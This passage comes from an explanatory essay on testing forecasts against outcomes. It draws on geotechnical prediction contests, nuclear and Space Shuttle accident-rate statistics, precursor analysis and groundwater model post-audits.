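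Design margins would have absorbed most of these errors. *Prediction, monitoring and evaluation of performance of geotechnical structures* (Negro, Karlsrud and colleagues, 2009) gives a typical safety factor of about 3 for foundations. A designer who predicted a capacity of 404 kilonewtons, the average entry, would then allow a load of only 135 kilonewtons. Under the same safety factor, the allowed load would have exceeded the true capacity for only three of the 50 entries. A profession can therefore have few collapses even when its capacity forecasts are heavily biased, so a record without collapses is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

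The settlement predictions erred in the other direction. At half the failure load, 45 of the 50 entries predicted too much settlement, and the median prediction was about 26 millimetres against a measured 6, which gives a model factor of 0.23. But the mean model factor is 1.73, which suggests that the entrants predicted too little. This is because one entry predicted 0.1 millimetres and so has a factor of 60; without it, the mean falls to 0.54. A mean of ratios is unreliable whenever a prediction can be close to zero, and the median or the geometric mean is safer.

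The accuracy of these settlement forecasts also depended on each entrant's own estimate of the failure load, because the organisers asked for settlement at a percentage of that load. An entrant who expected the footing to carry 404 kilonewtons calculated the "half-load" settlement at 202 kilonewtons, almost enough to make the real footing fail. Asking for the settlement at a fixed 100 kilonewtons would have separated errors in predicting settlement from errors in predicting the failure load.

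### The Ballina embankment

The main Ballina contest concerned the test embankment with vertical drains. It was held because many design-stage settlement predictions for the nearby motorway had proved inaccurate during construction, as Kelly explains in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*. Embankments up to 14 metres high had settled by as much as 6.4 metres in three years, according to Pineda, Kelly and colleagues (2019) in *The Ballina soft soil Field Testing Facility*.

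The test embankment was much smaller, 3 metres high and 80 metres long, with drains about 1.2 metres apart. Instruments recorded settlement, sideways movement and water pressure in the clay over three years. For the 2016 symposium, academics and practitioners submitted 28 predictions that the organisers counted as Class A. Of the settlement analyses, 57 percent used two-dimensional computer models, 34 percent assumed the clay compressed only vertically, and 9 percent were three-dimensional.

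Most entrants predicted too little settlement. Pineda and colleagues give a range of 0.45 to 1.40 metres after three years, which appears to be the range of predictions. Barron and colleagues cite a measured value of 1.52 metres, which would put the model factors between about 1.1 and 3.4. These forecasts were optimistic, but the settlement forecasts for the footing a short distance away were mostly far too cautious, so the Ballina forecasts did not consistently underestimate settlement.

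Entrants also got the timing wrong. They generally predicted that the embankment would settle faster than it did just after construction and more slowly than it did after the first year. They overestimated sideways movement at the end of construction and underestimated it three years later. They predicted the water pressure near the surface reasonably well, but at depths of 6 and 10 metres they expected it to fall faster than it did.

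Much of this pattern fits a common error among entrants, who overestimated the clay's permeability (how easily water flows through it) by a factor of about ten. Clay under a new load settles as water drains out, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to permeability. If half the settlement really takes 300 days, an engineer who sets the permeability ten times too high will predict 30 days. The predicted settlement curve then drops steeply and flattens while the real embankment is still sinking.

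That error was easy to make from the site data. Measured permeability varied a thousandfold with depth. The coefficient of consolidation, which determines how fast clay settles, fell from about 15 square metres per year to less than 1 as the load in the laboratory test increased and the clay's natural structure broke down. An entrant who used the value for undisturbed clay would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten.

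Permeability mainly affects the speed of settlement, so the low totals probably had another cause. Pineda and colleagues remark that engineers seem not to have learned how loading rate affects clay. Clay resists fast loading better, and laboratory tests load a sample far faster than an embankment loads the ground. Pineda and colleagues therefore multiplied their laboratory yield stresses by 0.84. The yield stress is the pressure at which the clay starts to compress readily. Without the correction, an engineer would overestimate it by about 19 percent and so predict too little settlement.

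The entrants all used the same site investigation but chose very different parameters. Some practitioners relied on experience and rules of thumb. Pineda and colleagues conclude that choosing soil parameters from test results is highly subjective, "contrary to what should be expected". They recommend a systematic process: good samples, good tests, a suitable soil model, and a check that the model reproduces the laboratory tests before it is applied to the site. Doherty and colleagues would go further and have software read the site data directly. Either remedy should reduce the scatter between engineers but could leave the bias unchanged, because engineers following a standard procedure with the wrong permeability would all make the same error.

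Measuring several quantities helped expose lucky results. *Predicted and measured behaviour of a test embankment on Ballina clay* describes a contest entry that modelled the soft clay as one uniform layer. Its settlement prediction agreed well with the measurements, but its predictions of water pressure and sideways movement did not, so a score based on settlement alone would have overstated how well the entrants understood the clay. The more recent *Blind Prediction Contest* (Machacek, Liaudat and Zachert, 2025) used 45 sensors in a test of a model pile pushed sideways in dense sand, and scored predictions of force, displacement, rotation and strain separately.

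### One site with many engineers, or one method at many sites

In a contest, the engineers all predict the same measured value, so the scatter of the model factors shows how much they disagree. In a database of load tests, researchers usually apply one method to many structures, so the scatter shows how much the method's accuracy varies between them. An engineer choosing a safety margin needs the scatter from the database, but also has to remember that a colleague might have put different numbers into the same method.

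Databases can also reveal biases that an overall average hides. Jardine, Yang and Guo, in *Design method reliability assessment from an extended database of axial load tests*, used 117 high-quality tests of piles driven into sand to look for bias in nine prediction methods. They found it critically important to account for a pile's age since driving, whether its end was open or closed, and whether the test pushed or pulled it. Suppose a method has a mean factor of 0.8 for piles in tension and 1.2 for piles in compression. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean is the ideal 1.0, even though the method typically overestimates the strength of piles in tension.

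*Variability in Geostructural Performance Predictions* (Tang, Phoon and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from load-test and case-history databases, comparisons of numerical analyses with field measurements, prediction events and benchmark exercises, and an international survey of engineering practice. It covers foundations, embankments and slopes, reinforced soil walls, excavations and tunnels, and gives most results as model factors. Earlier reviews took such statistics only from the databases. The additional sources are valuable because database studies leave out much of what goes wrong when many people interpret the same borehole. Comparisons with field measurements still need care, since engineers often run the analysis after they have seen the readings.

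Bias and scatter differ greatly from one structure to the next:

| Structure and quantity | Evidence | Model factor |
|---|---|---|
| Footing on soft clay, capacity | 50 entries, Doherty and colleagues | Mean 0.69, coefficient of variation 0.49 |
| Same footing, settlement at half load | 50 entries, Doherty and colleagues | Median 0.23 |
| Embankment on drained clay, settlement | 28 entries, Pineda and colleagues | About 1.1 to 3.4 |
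| Highway embankment, settlement | Monitoring along 410 metres, *Resolving major discrepancies between predicted and monitored settlements of a highway embankment* | Below 0.2 to nearly 4 |
| Bored pile in Dubai, capacity in compression | One test, Poulos | At least 1.3 |

The factors for the highway embankment varied about twentyfold along a single structure, so a mean near 1 would have concealed serious errors in both directions. Predictions of pile settlement show a similar range of error. *The DINGO database of axial pile load tests for the UK* (2021) warns that established methods can be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. For pile capacity, Negro and colleagues report that modern tests often find piles carrying much more than design codes predict. This is consistent with the optimistic predictions for the Ballina footing, because codes are meant to be cautious, while contest entrants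 are supposed to give their best estimate.

Many load tests give only a minimum for a pile's capacity, which is why the last row of the table includes the words "at least". Poulos's pile reached 30 meganewtons, but its real capacity may have been higher. *Murphy's Law and the Pile Prediction* describes a contest for American pile-driving contractors in which the organisers ran out of weight to push against at 1,250 kilonewtons. Static calculations had put the capacity anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 kilonewtons, so the test showed that 1,000 was too low but not whether 1,300 or 2,000 was closer. Analysts should keep such cases and mark the factor as a minimum, because discarding them would remove the strongest piles and make the method look more optimistic than it is.

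### Scoring a stated range

An engineer who gives a range as well as a best estimate can also be wrong about their uncertainty. The basic check is to count how often outcomes fall inside the ranges. For 80 percent ranges, about 10 percent of outcomes should fall above the range and about 10 percent below.

If the engineer with the five embankments had stated an 80 percent range from 0.70 to 1.43 times each prediction, only the first embankment, with a factor of 1.6, would have fallen outside it. One miss in five is what the engineer should expect, but five cases are too few to judge the ranges. If a longer series has too many misses and nearly all are above the range, the engineer should probably move the ranges up before widening them.

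Counting only how often outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges would reward very wide ranges. The interval score prevents this because it penalizes width as well as misses. For an 80 percent range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and a lower score is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted share of misses, here 2/0.2. If an embankment settles 250 millimetres, a range of 140 to 286 scores 146. A vague range of 0 to 600 scores 600. An overconfident range of 190 to 210 is only 20 wide but misses by 40, so it scores 420. Over many forecasts, engineers get the best average score by stating the range they believe.

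The entries to a contest can't be pooled as if they were separate trials. Fifty ranges for one footing are all checked against the same outcome, so if the clay happens to be unusually weak, fifty well-calibrated engineers may all miss. Judging one engineer's ranges takes many sites, and contests add these slowly. Geo-Congress, an American geotechnical conference, held its seventeenth annual prediction contest in 2026, on the capacity of auger-cast piles (*17th Annual National GeoPrediction Rules* (2026)), but a team that entered every year would have only 17 results. Kelly notes that the Ballina organisers did ask entrants to comment on the uncertainty of their predictions, but a comment such as "moderately uncertain" can't be scored as a hit or a miss.

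### What contests cannot show

Contest conditions are unusual. The researchers at Ballina drilled more than 15 boreholes and tested samples of much better quality than most projects can afford, so engineers on an ordinary job might do worse. But organisers tend to choose difficult ground, so entrants might do better on ordinary soil. A contest that loads a footing to failure also tests a load that a properly designed footing never carries.

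The stakes are also low. Nobody will build a structure based on a contest entry, and an entrant may spend an evening on a problem that a design office would work on for weeks and then have a second engineer check. In the contest on the sideways-loaded pile, the organisers at TU Darmstadt promised to announce the highest-scoring teams, which gives entrants a reason to try, but they lose little if they are badly wrong.

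Entrants are also volunteers. The University of Western Australia (2015) published an open call for both Ballina contests, and Doherty and colleagues advertised theirs on LinkedIn and Twitter. Doherty and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and whether the entrant was a student, an academic or a practitioner, so the 11 undergraduate entries among the 50 in the footing contest do not seem to explain the poor results. They also suggest that predictions have not improved since the 1990s footing contest on sand, but that is harder to accept on this evidence because the soils, questions and entrants were all different.

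Real projects give some support to the Ballina embankment result. The University of Newcastle lists motorway schemes in New South Wales and Queensland where fills settled more than expected, during construction and after opening. These cases show that settlement forecasts can be too low even when the engineers are paid and accountable, but the list is a collection of problem cases, so it can't show how common such errors are.

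A contest also scores only the first forecast, but engineers on a project can revise theirs. On the Ballina Bypass, the engineers monitored the ground as they built and changed their plans when the readings did not match the design. Kelly reports that this overcame the effects of the inaccurate predictions, though it cost money.

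## Testing forecasts of rare accidents

Every loaded embankment settles, so engineers always have a measurement to compare with their prediction. Most reactors never have a core damage accident, so anyone checking a forecast of core damage frequency has only a count of accidents, often zero, and the operating time it covers. The basic test is to calculate how probable that count would be if the forecast were right.

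### What a count of accidents can show

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the expected number over an exposure T is λT. The Poisson formula then gives the probability of exactly n accidents:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

Two events can be enough to refute a forecast. When Boeing sought certification for its 787 airliner, it estimated that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) notes that they vented smoke twice in 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of events in that time was 0.0052, and the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 74,000 for two or more.

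Confirming a low accident rate takes a lot of exposure. If each of n trials has the same probability p of an accident, the chance of no accidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n trials without an accident, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. With 95 percent confidence, 300 accident-free flights rule out only a risk above about 1 in 100 per flight. Lowering the bound to one in a million per year would take about three million accident-free years.

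Suppose a plant has run for forty years without an accident. If the true accident rate is one in a million per year, the chance of such a record is 99.996 percent. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is still 96.1 percent. The record favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.04, which is very weak evidence. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/40 per year, or one accident every 13 years.

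People often treat an accident-free record as stronger evidence of safety than it is. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Raju calculates that even if Indian reactors averaged one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, they would have had a 67 percent chance of reaching a later total of 394 reactor-years without one. WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 reactor study, also called it significant that about 200 reactor-years had passed without a core melting. At the study's forecast rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of no melt in 200 reactor-years is 99 percent, but at a rate twenty times higher it is still 82 percent.

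### Three accidents or five damaged cores

The world's reactors together provide a stronger test. By the end of 2012 they had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency figures that Raju uses. Somewhat more than 400 reactors are operating, so the total grows by roughly 400 a year and has now passed 20,000.

If total exposure is rounded to 20,000 reactor-years, a forecast of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years implies two events, and a forecast of one per 100,000 implies 0.2. The three best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima damaged three cores, so the count is three accidents or five cores.

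| Observed count | Probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 32 percent | 0.11 percent (1 in 870) |
| Five or more | 5.3 percent | 0.0002 percent (1 in 440,000) |

Three accidents are unremarkable under the higher rate but very surprising under the lower one. Five core failures would be somewhat surprising even under the higher rate, but that row assumes the cores failed independently. The same tsunami struck all three units at Fukushima, so the figure of 1 in 440,000 greatly exaggerates how surprising the record is.

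Raju insists on counting Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors contributes its own years to the total exposure. He is right for estimating the average rate per reactor, since an average remains valid when failures cluster. But a Poisson test requires independent events, so it is better to count Fukushima as one accident for that test. The forecast of 1 in 100,000 fits badly with either count.

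### Published comparisons with the accident record

Raju adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany to the three accidents, which gives eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. He compares this rate with the forecasts for three designs offered to India. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, the American company Westinghouse put its AP1000 at 5.09 × 10⁻⁷, and India's nuclear operator gave 10⁻⁷ for Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. At the EPR's forecast rate, about 0.01 damaged cores would be expected in 15,247 reactor-years.

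He first assumes that all accident rates are equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the eight accidents and calculates the probability that the true rate is as low as the forecast. For the EPR he gets 5 × 10⁻²⁴, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident. He warns against treating such figures as precise, but concludes that the record overwhelmingly contradicts the forecasts.

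To answer the objection that the accidents happened in older reactors of other designs, Raju uses a second model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability for the EPR is still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But this model assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the earliest commercial reactors. Areva's forecast is about 740 times lower than the historical average, so the assumption almost rules it out before the accident data are considered. Raju says that readers can choose a different limit, but his published figures depend on this one. His calculation does show that accident rates in past reactors were not as low as Areva's forecast, but data from those reactors can't settle whether the rate for a new design is.

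It is fairer to test a forecast for reactors that were running at the time. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) compare WASH-1400's forecast of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the three accidents that occurred in about 15,000, a rate four times as high. If the forecast were right, the expected number of accidents would be 0.75, and three or more would occur about 4 percent of the time. They also suggest that the ratio was as high as ten in the early years, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. That larger ratio is partly due to ending the count soon after an accident.

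However, WASH-1400 was about American reactors, which excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident in about 3,840 American reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate implies an expected 0.19 accidents over that period and a 17 percent chance of at least one. On that evidence, the study may have been right or several times too optimistic.

Estimates from the accident record also vary considerably. Siu and colleagues collected several published after Fukushima, ranging from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The highest covers only boiling-water reactors with either of two containment types and counts Fukushima as three events in 1,900 reactor-years. One of the lower estimates, 2 × 10⁻⁴, covers all power reactors and counts Fukushima as one event. Estimates also depend on the period chosen. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear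 reactors?* cites an assessment in which Fukushima raised the estimated near-term risk enough to cancel out the reduction from thirty years of safety improvements.

### Can different reactors be counted together?

In recent risk assessments of 61 American reactors, the estimated core damage frequencies range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Siu and colleagues do not think the higher worldwide accident rates discredit these estimates, because they reject pooling whole plants to calculate an accident rate. Owners have also changed their plants after accidents and after risk assessments. The NRC staff consider the worldwide rate too coarse for regulatory decisions but accept that a large gap between it and the assessments should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

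This is a good reason not to assign the worldwide rate to one particular reactor, but the assessments can still be tested together. If reactors fail independently, the total number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution even when every reactor has a different rate, and the expected total is the sum of the individual forecasts.

This test is slow. Siu and colleagues add up the forecasts for American reactors and get about 0.005 core damage accidents per year, or one in 200 years. If the true figure were ten times higher, the country would still have a 61 percent chance of getting through a decade without an accident, so even an error that large could easily go unnoticed.

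The American accident record is compatible with the assessments. From the single accident at Three Mile Island, Siu and colleagues estimate a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90 percent range from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴. The average assessment of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lies inside that range, but an average ten times higher would too.

### The Space Shuttle

In 135 Space Shuttle flights between 1981 and 2011, NASA lost two vehicles and their crews, *Challenger* on the 25th flight in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. This accident rate is much higher than any reactor's, so even a short record can be enough to tell forecasts apart.

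Forecasts of the risk of losing a Shuttle varied widely before the *Challenger* accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* attributes the higher estimate to working engineers and the lower to management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A NASA official later said the earlier estimate had been 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Benjamin and colleagues show an analysis by Weatherwax that put the risk at 1 in 35.

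| Forecast risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 22 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 35 | 52 percent | 90 percent |

The middle column gives the fairer test, because NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after the 25th flight. The loss of *Challenger* alone was strong evidence against the two lowest estimates.

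Before the accident, NASA had access to the range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket and that special care might achieve a little better than 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk per flight. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes how NASA assessed the danger of launching a spacecraft carrying plutonium. A study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA replaced it with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, on the basis of "engineering judgment".

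Feynman's figure of 1 in 50 turned out to be pessimistic. It implies more than five catastrophic booster failures in 270 booster flights, but there was only one, which destroyed *Challenger*. The loss of *Columbia* does not count as a booster failure, because it broke up after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. NASA redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*, which may explain much of the difference.

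In 2011 NASA used the latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to recalculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at various dates (Hamlin, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, 2011). The estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes, and then changed in steps. Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk fell by about 40 percent after the post-*Challenger* redesign. It rose by about 80 percent when NASA changed how it applied foam to the tank, which led to more debris strikes, and fell by about 35 percent after *Columbia*.

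If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* had about a 12 percent chance of happening. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 8 after 24 flights, so NASA's safety record could not have ruled out the 1 in 12 risk that its own analysts later calculated.

The recalculation was still made by people who knew what had gone wrong, and the flights can't confirm the exact figure, since one loss in 25 flights is slightly more probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 35 than if it was 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have given at the time. This result depends on their judgment of what analysts would have known, but it suggests that honest use of the best methods would have reduced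 NASA's error without eliminating it.

### Learning from near-accidents

Precursors are events that could have led to an accident but did not. They are more common than accidents, so they provide data sooner. On shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident, for example, hot gas eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. An engineer could have counted each case of erosion as a precursor.

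The NRC runs a programme, mandated by Congress, that collects accident precursors and reports on them annually. Its analysts examine actual events and degraded conditions, such as a safety system that would not have worked if the operators had needed it. They enter what happened into a risk model of the plant and calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the model gives a 1 in 100 chance that the other generator would also have failed and that nobody could have restored power in time, the event's conditional core damage probability is 0.01.

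Adding the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rough accident rate. If 1,000 reactor-years without core damage include one event that scores 0.01 and twenty that score 0.001, the total is 0.03, or three core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. One estimate listed by Siu and colleagues, which combines precursor scores with actual accidents, is 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for American reactors at inland sites.

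Such a total is only partly independent of the forecast it is meant to check. The frequency of the events is observed, but their scores come from a risk model. If the model omits a route to core damage, a near-accident along that route gets a low score or none. The total can also be too high, because an accident that passes through two precursor stages counts twice.

Precursors can also help with the dispute over pooling. In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers describe a method for industrial plants that starts with counts of outcomes such as small leaks, large leaks and fires over 20 to 30 years. The method treats each plant's rate as a draw from a sector-wide distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution from all the plants' data, then updates it with the plant's own record.

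As an invented example, suppose the sector's experience is treated as equivalent to two leaks in 100 plant-years, and one plant has had three leaks in 50 years. The sector's rate is 0.02 leaks per plant-year and the plant's own is 0.06. Analysts usually combine Poisson counts with a gamma distribution, which gives a new estimate of (2 + 3)/(100 + 50), or about 0.033. The plant's own record counts for more as it gets longer. The method depends on companies sharing their failure data, and Pasman and Rogers complain that many will not because they fear publicity and lawsuits.

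People can also mistake precursors for evidence of safety. Before one Shuttle flight, officials noted that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring had failed in an experiment, and they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so the next erosion might be three times as deep. Counting eroded rings would have helped only if someone had treated them as failures.

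### Checking components and human errors

Analysts can test the parts of a risk assessment more easily than its estimate of total risk. Pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, and so do some larger systems. Siu and colleagues report that for four out of five types of safety system, reliability estimates from operating records agreed reasonably well with those in risk assessments. Data on the fifth type were too sparse for a proper comparison. The agreement only weakly confirms assessments that drew on the same records.

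Ground tests can supply operating time that the finished system lacks. By 1986 the Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, compared with about 500 seconds in a mission. They had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, or about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA management had claimed 1 in 100,000.

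Accurate failure rates for individual components can still produce a badly wrong estimate of total risk if one cause can disable many components. Raju illustrates this with Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled all but one. Even a complete record of ordinary generator failures would not have revealed that a single event could do this.

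Estimates of human error are harder to test than estimates of pump failure. An operator may face a particular emergency once in a career or never, so a plant's records seldom contain enough cases to calculate an error rate. Mistakes in the estimates also multiply. If an accident sequence requires two independent human errors and the analyst sets the probability of each ten times too low, the estimated frequency of the sequence will be 100 times too low.

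Even a well-measured error rate covers only a mistake the analyst thought to include. Benjamin and colleagues note that risk assessments usually leave out errors in which operators do something nobody anticipated. They attribute Chernobyl to such errors, which risk analyses of the time did not cover.

### When several teams assess the same plant

Rae and colleagues' main evidence against the accuracy of risk totals comes from benchmark exercises, which compare different teams' estimates and so do not require any accidents. In the three sets of exercises they review, teams used the same source data to estimate quantities such as the likelihood that a gas release would kill members of the public. The estimates often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and some differed by a factor of a million.

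These spreads set a minimum size for the error. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 32 or more, because the larger of the two errors is smallest when the true value lies midway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale. If they differ by a factor of a million, at least one is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. A forecast with errors that large can show whether a plant meets a numerical safety target only if the forecast is very far from the target.

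The exercises cannot show which team's estimate was closest to the true risk. Agreement would not have proved that anyone was right, since all the teams could have omitted the same hazard. The teams also chose their own methods, and a standard that prescribed the methods and data, as some nuclear standards partly do, might have reduced the spread. The figure of six orders of magnitude should therefore not be applied to every industry. Rae and colleagues found no studies that contradicted the benchmark results.

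### Whether the ranking can be right when the total is wrong

In 2004 George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, defended quantitative risk assessment on grounds other than the accuracy of its totals. As Rae and colleagues summarise his argument, putting numbers on risks helps people prioritise accident scenarios, discuss them, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where they need more research. An owner with money for one improvement may only need to know which hazard is worst.

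A risk assessment can get the total risk wrong and still correctly estimate the benefit of a change. Suppose an assessment gives a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a new pump would reduce it to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst has left out earthquakes, which add another 10 × 10⁻⁵, the true figures are 15 × 10⁻⁵ and 14 × 10⁻⁵. The original total was too low by a factor of three, but the benefit of the pump is the same as long as the pump makes no difference in an earthquake. Siu and colleagues make the same point about the NRC's use of such differences. The assessment's ranking of risks is wrong, however, because it omits earthquakes, the largest contributor.

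Such omissions do occur. Early nuclear risk assessments concentrated on reactors at power. Then a French study found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable, which led the NRC to commission its own analyses. Analysts corrected the ranking without waiting for an accident, but people who had relied on the earlier assessments would have overlooked shutdown risk.

The Shuttle's risk rankings also changed. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues' *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* describes the purpose of NASA's model as finding the main contributors to risk. Earlier assessments had attributed most of the risk to the first nine minutes of flight, but *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* reports a later one that attributed about half to collisions with space debris. The plutonium study that Jones describes did correctly identify the boosters as the greatest danger before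 *Challenger*, but NASA then gave them a failure rate so low that the danger no longer seemed urgent. An organisation can use a ranking to decide which risk to address first, but it also needs a roughly correct estimate of the total risk to decide whether to act at all.

A forecast can also get the total number of accidents right but rank the types of accident wrongly. The National Academies published a model of runway accidents, such as aircraft running off the end or landing short, and checked it against eight American airports not used to build it. The model predicted 3.9 accidents per 10 million take-offs and landings, and the observed rate since 1981 was 4.0. The close match was partly luck, because there were only 15 accidents and the researchers had to estimate much of the early traffic by assuming 5 percent growth a year. The model predicted more than twice the observed rate of landing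 overruns but only a third of the observed rate of take-off overruns. It ranked landing overruns as the most frequent type of accident per operation, but at these airports both take-off overruns and aircraft veering off the side on landing were more frequent.

With so few accidents of each type, chance could account for much of that reshuffling. But anyone who defends an assessment for its ranking can still run the same check by filing the ranked list beforehand and later comparing it with the causes of accidents and precursors. Most of the data would come from precursors. An analyst who had no part in the assessment should classify them, because the people who produced it may be inclined to put an unexpected event under a hazard they had already listed.

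## Finding out why a forecast missed

Suppose a hydrologist forecasts that pumping for irrigation will lower the water table by 10 metres in ten years, and it falls by 12. If farmers pumped more than anyone expected, the hydrologist's model may be sound and only the estimate of demand needs correcting. If the hydrologist wrongly assumed that a river would refill the aquifer (the layer of sand or rock that holds the water), a better estimate of demand will not fix the next forecast. An investigator can separate the possible causes by checking them in this order:

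1. The measurement of the outcome. Someone may have read a well too soon after its pump stopped, when the water had not yet risen back. A plant that records only half its leaks will seem to have beaten its forecast.
2. The mitigations. The contractor may never have installed a drain that the forecast relied on, or the drain may have clogged.
3. The conditions of use. The investigator compares the actual load, traffic, weather or pumping with what the forecaster assumed, and reruns the original model with the actual figures.
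4. The inputs that describe the system itself, such as how much water the sand can hold. The investigator measures these again and reruns the model once more.
5. The mechanism. Any error that remains probably comes from the model's account of how the system works, such as a missing failure mode or a boundary in the wrong place.

The mechanism comes last because an analyst who starts there can nearly always find some change to the model that fits the result. For the same reason, the new inputs in step 4 have to come from fresh measurements, not from refitting the model to the outcome as the Ballina teams did.

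Blaming the mechanism for the remaining error is only an inference, because any mistakes in the first four steps also contribute to that error. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, point out that there is often no simple way to tell whether a prediction failed because the main hypothesis was wrong or because a supporting assumption was. The investigator should therefore look for direct evidence, for example by drilling a borehole where the model has a boundary.

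### Splitting one error into two

The rerun in step 3 is the most useful tool, because it needs only the original model and a record of what happened. Suppose the hydrologist assumed farmers would pump 50 million cubic metres a year, and they pumped 80 million. In this model, the water table falls in proportion to pumping.

| | Pumping (million m³ per year) | Fall in water table (m) |
|---|---|---|
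| Original forecast | 50 | 10 |
| Original model, actual pumping | 80 | 16 |
| Measured | 80 | 12 |

The wrong pumping figure made the forecast 6 metres too low, and the model itself made it 4 metres too high. These errors mostly cancelled, so the forecast missed by only 2 metres. Someone who saw only the final miss might raise the next forecast by 20 percent. If farmers go on pumping 80 million, the raised forecast would be 19.2 metres, but the aquifer's past behaviour suggests 12.

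The size of each part of the error depends on which correction is made first. If the investigator corrects the model first and keeps the old pumping figure, the predicted fall is 7.5 metres, so the model accounts for 2.5 metres of error and the pumping for 4.5. Ratios don't depend on the order when the effects multiply, as they do here. Actual pumping was 1.6 times the assumed figure, and the water table fell 0.75 times as far as the rerun predicted. Their product is 1.2, the overall model factor. In more complicated models even the ratios can depend on the order, so the investigator should state which correction came first.

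A forecast can be rerun only if someone has kept a working copy of the original model. Most published examples of splitting a forecast's error into parts come from groundwater studies, but OpenAI has also done this for a forecast about its own AI models.

### What groundwater post-audits found

In a post-audit, hydrologists compare an old model forecast with later measurements. The method suits groundwater because forecasts often extend a decade or more ahead and hydrologists can keep taking measurements from observation wells in the meantime.

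Hydrologists fitted a groundwater model to about 40 years of records from central Arizona, ending in 1964, and used it to forecast water levels for the next ten years. *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (Konikow, 1986) compared the forecasts with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average, and the standard deviation of the errors was 47 feet (14 metres).

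Konikow found that the forecasters' wrong assumption about total pumping could explain the bias in their forecast. It did not explain the scatter, because the largest errors in water level did not occur where the pumping estimates were furthest off. He suggests that the errors may have come from modeling a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional, or from ignoring the way land sinks as water leaves it. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, was about 87 feet. Removing the bias would have reduced it to 47 feet, so even a perfect forecast of total pumping would have left large errors at individual wells.

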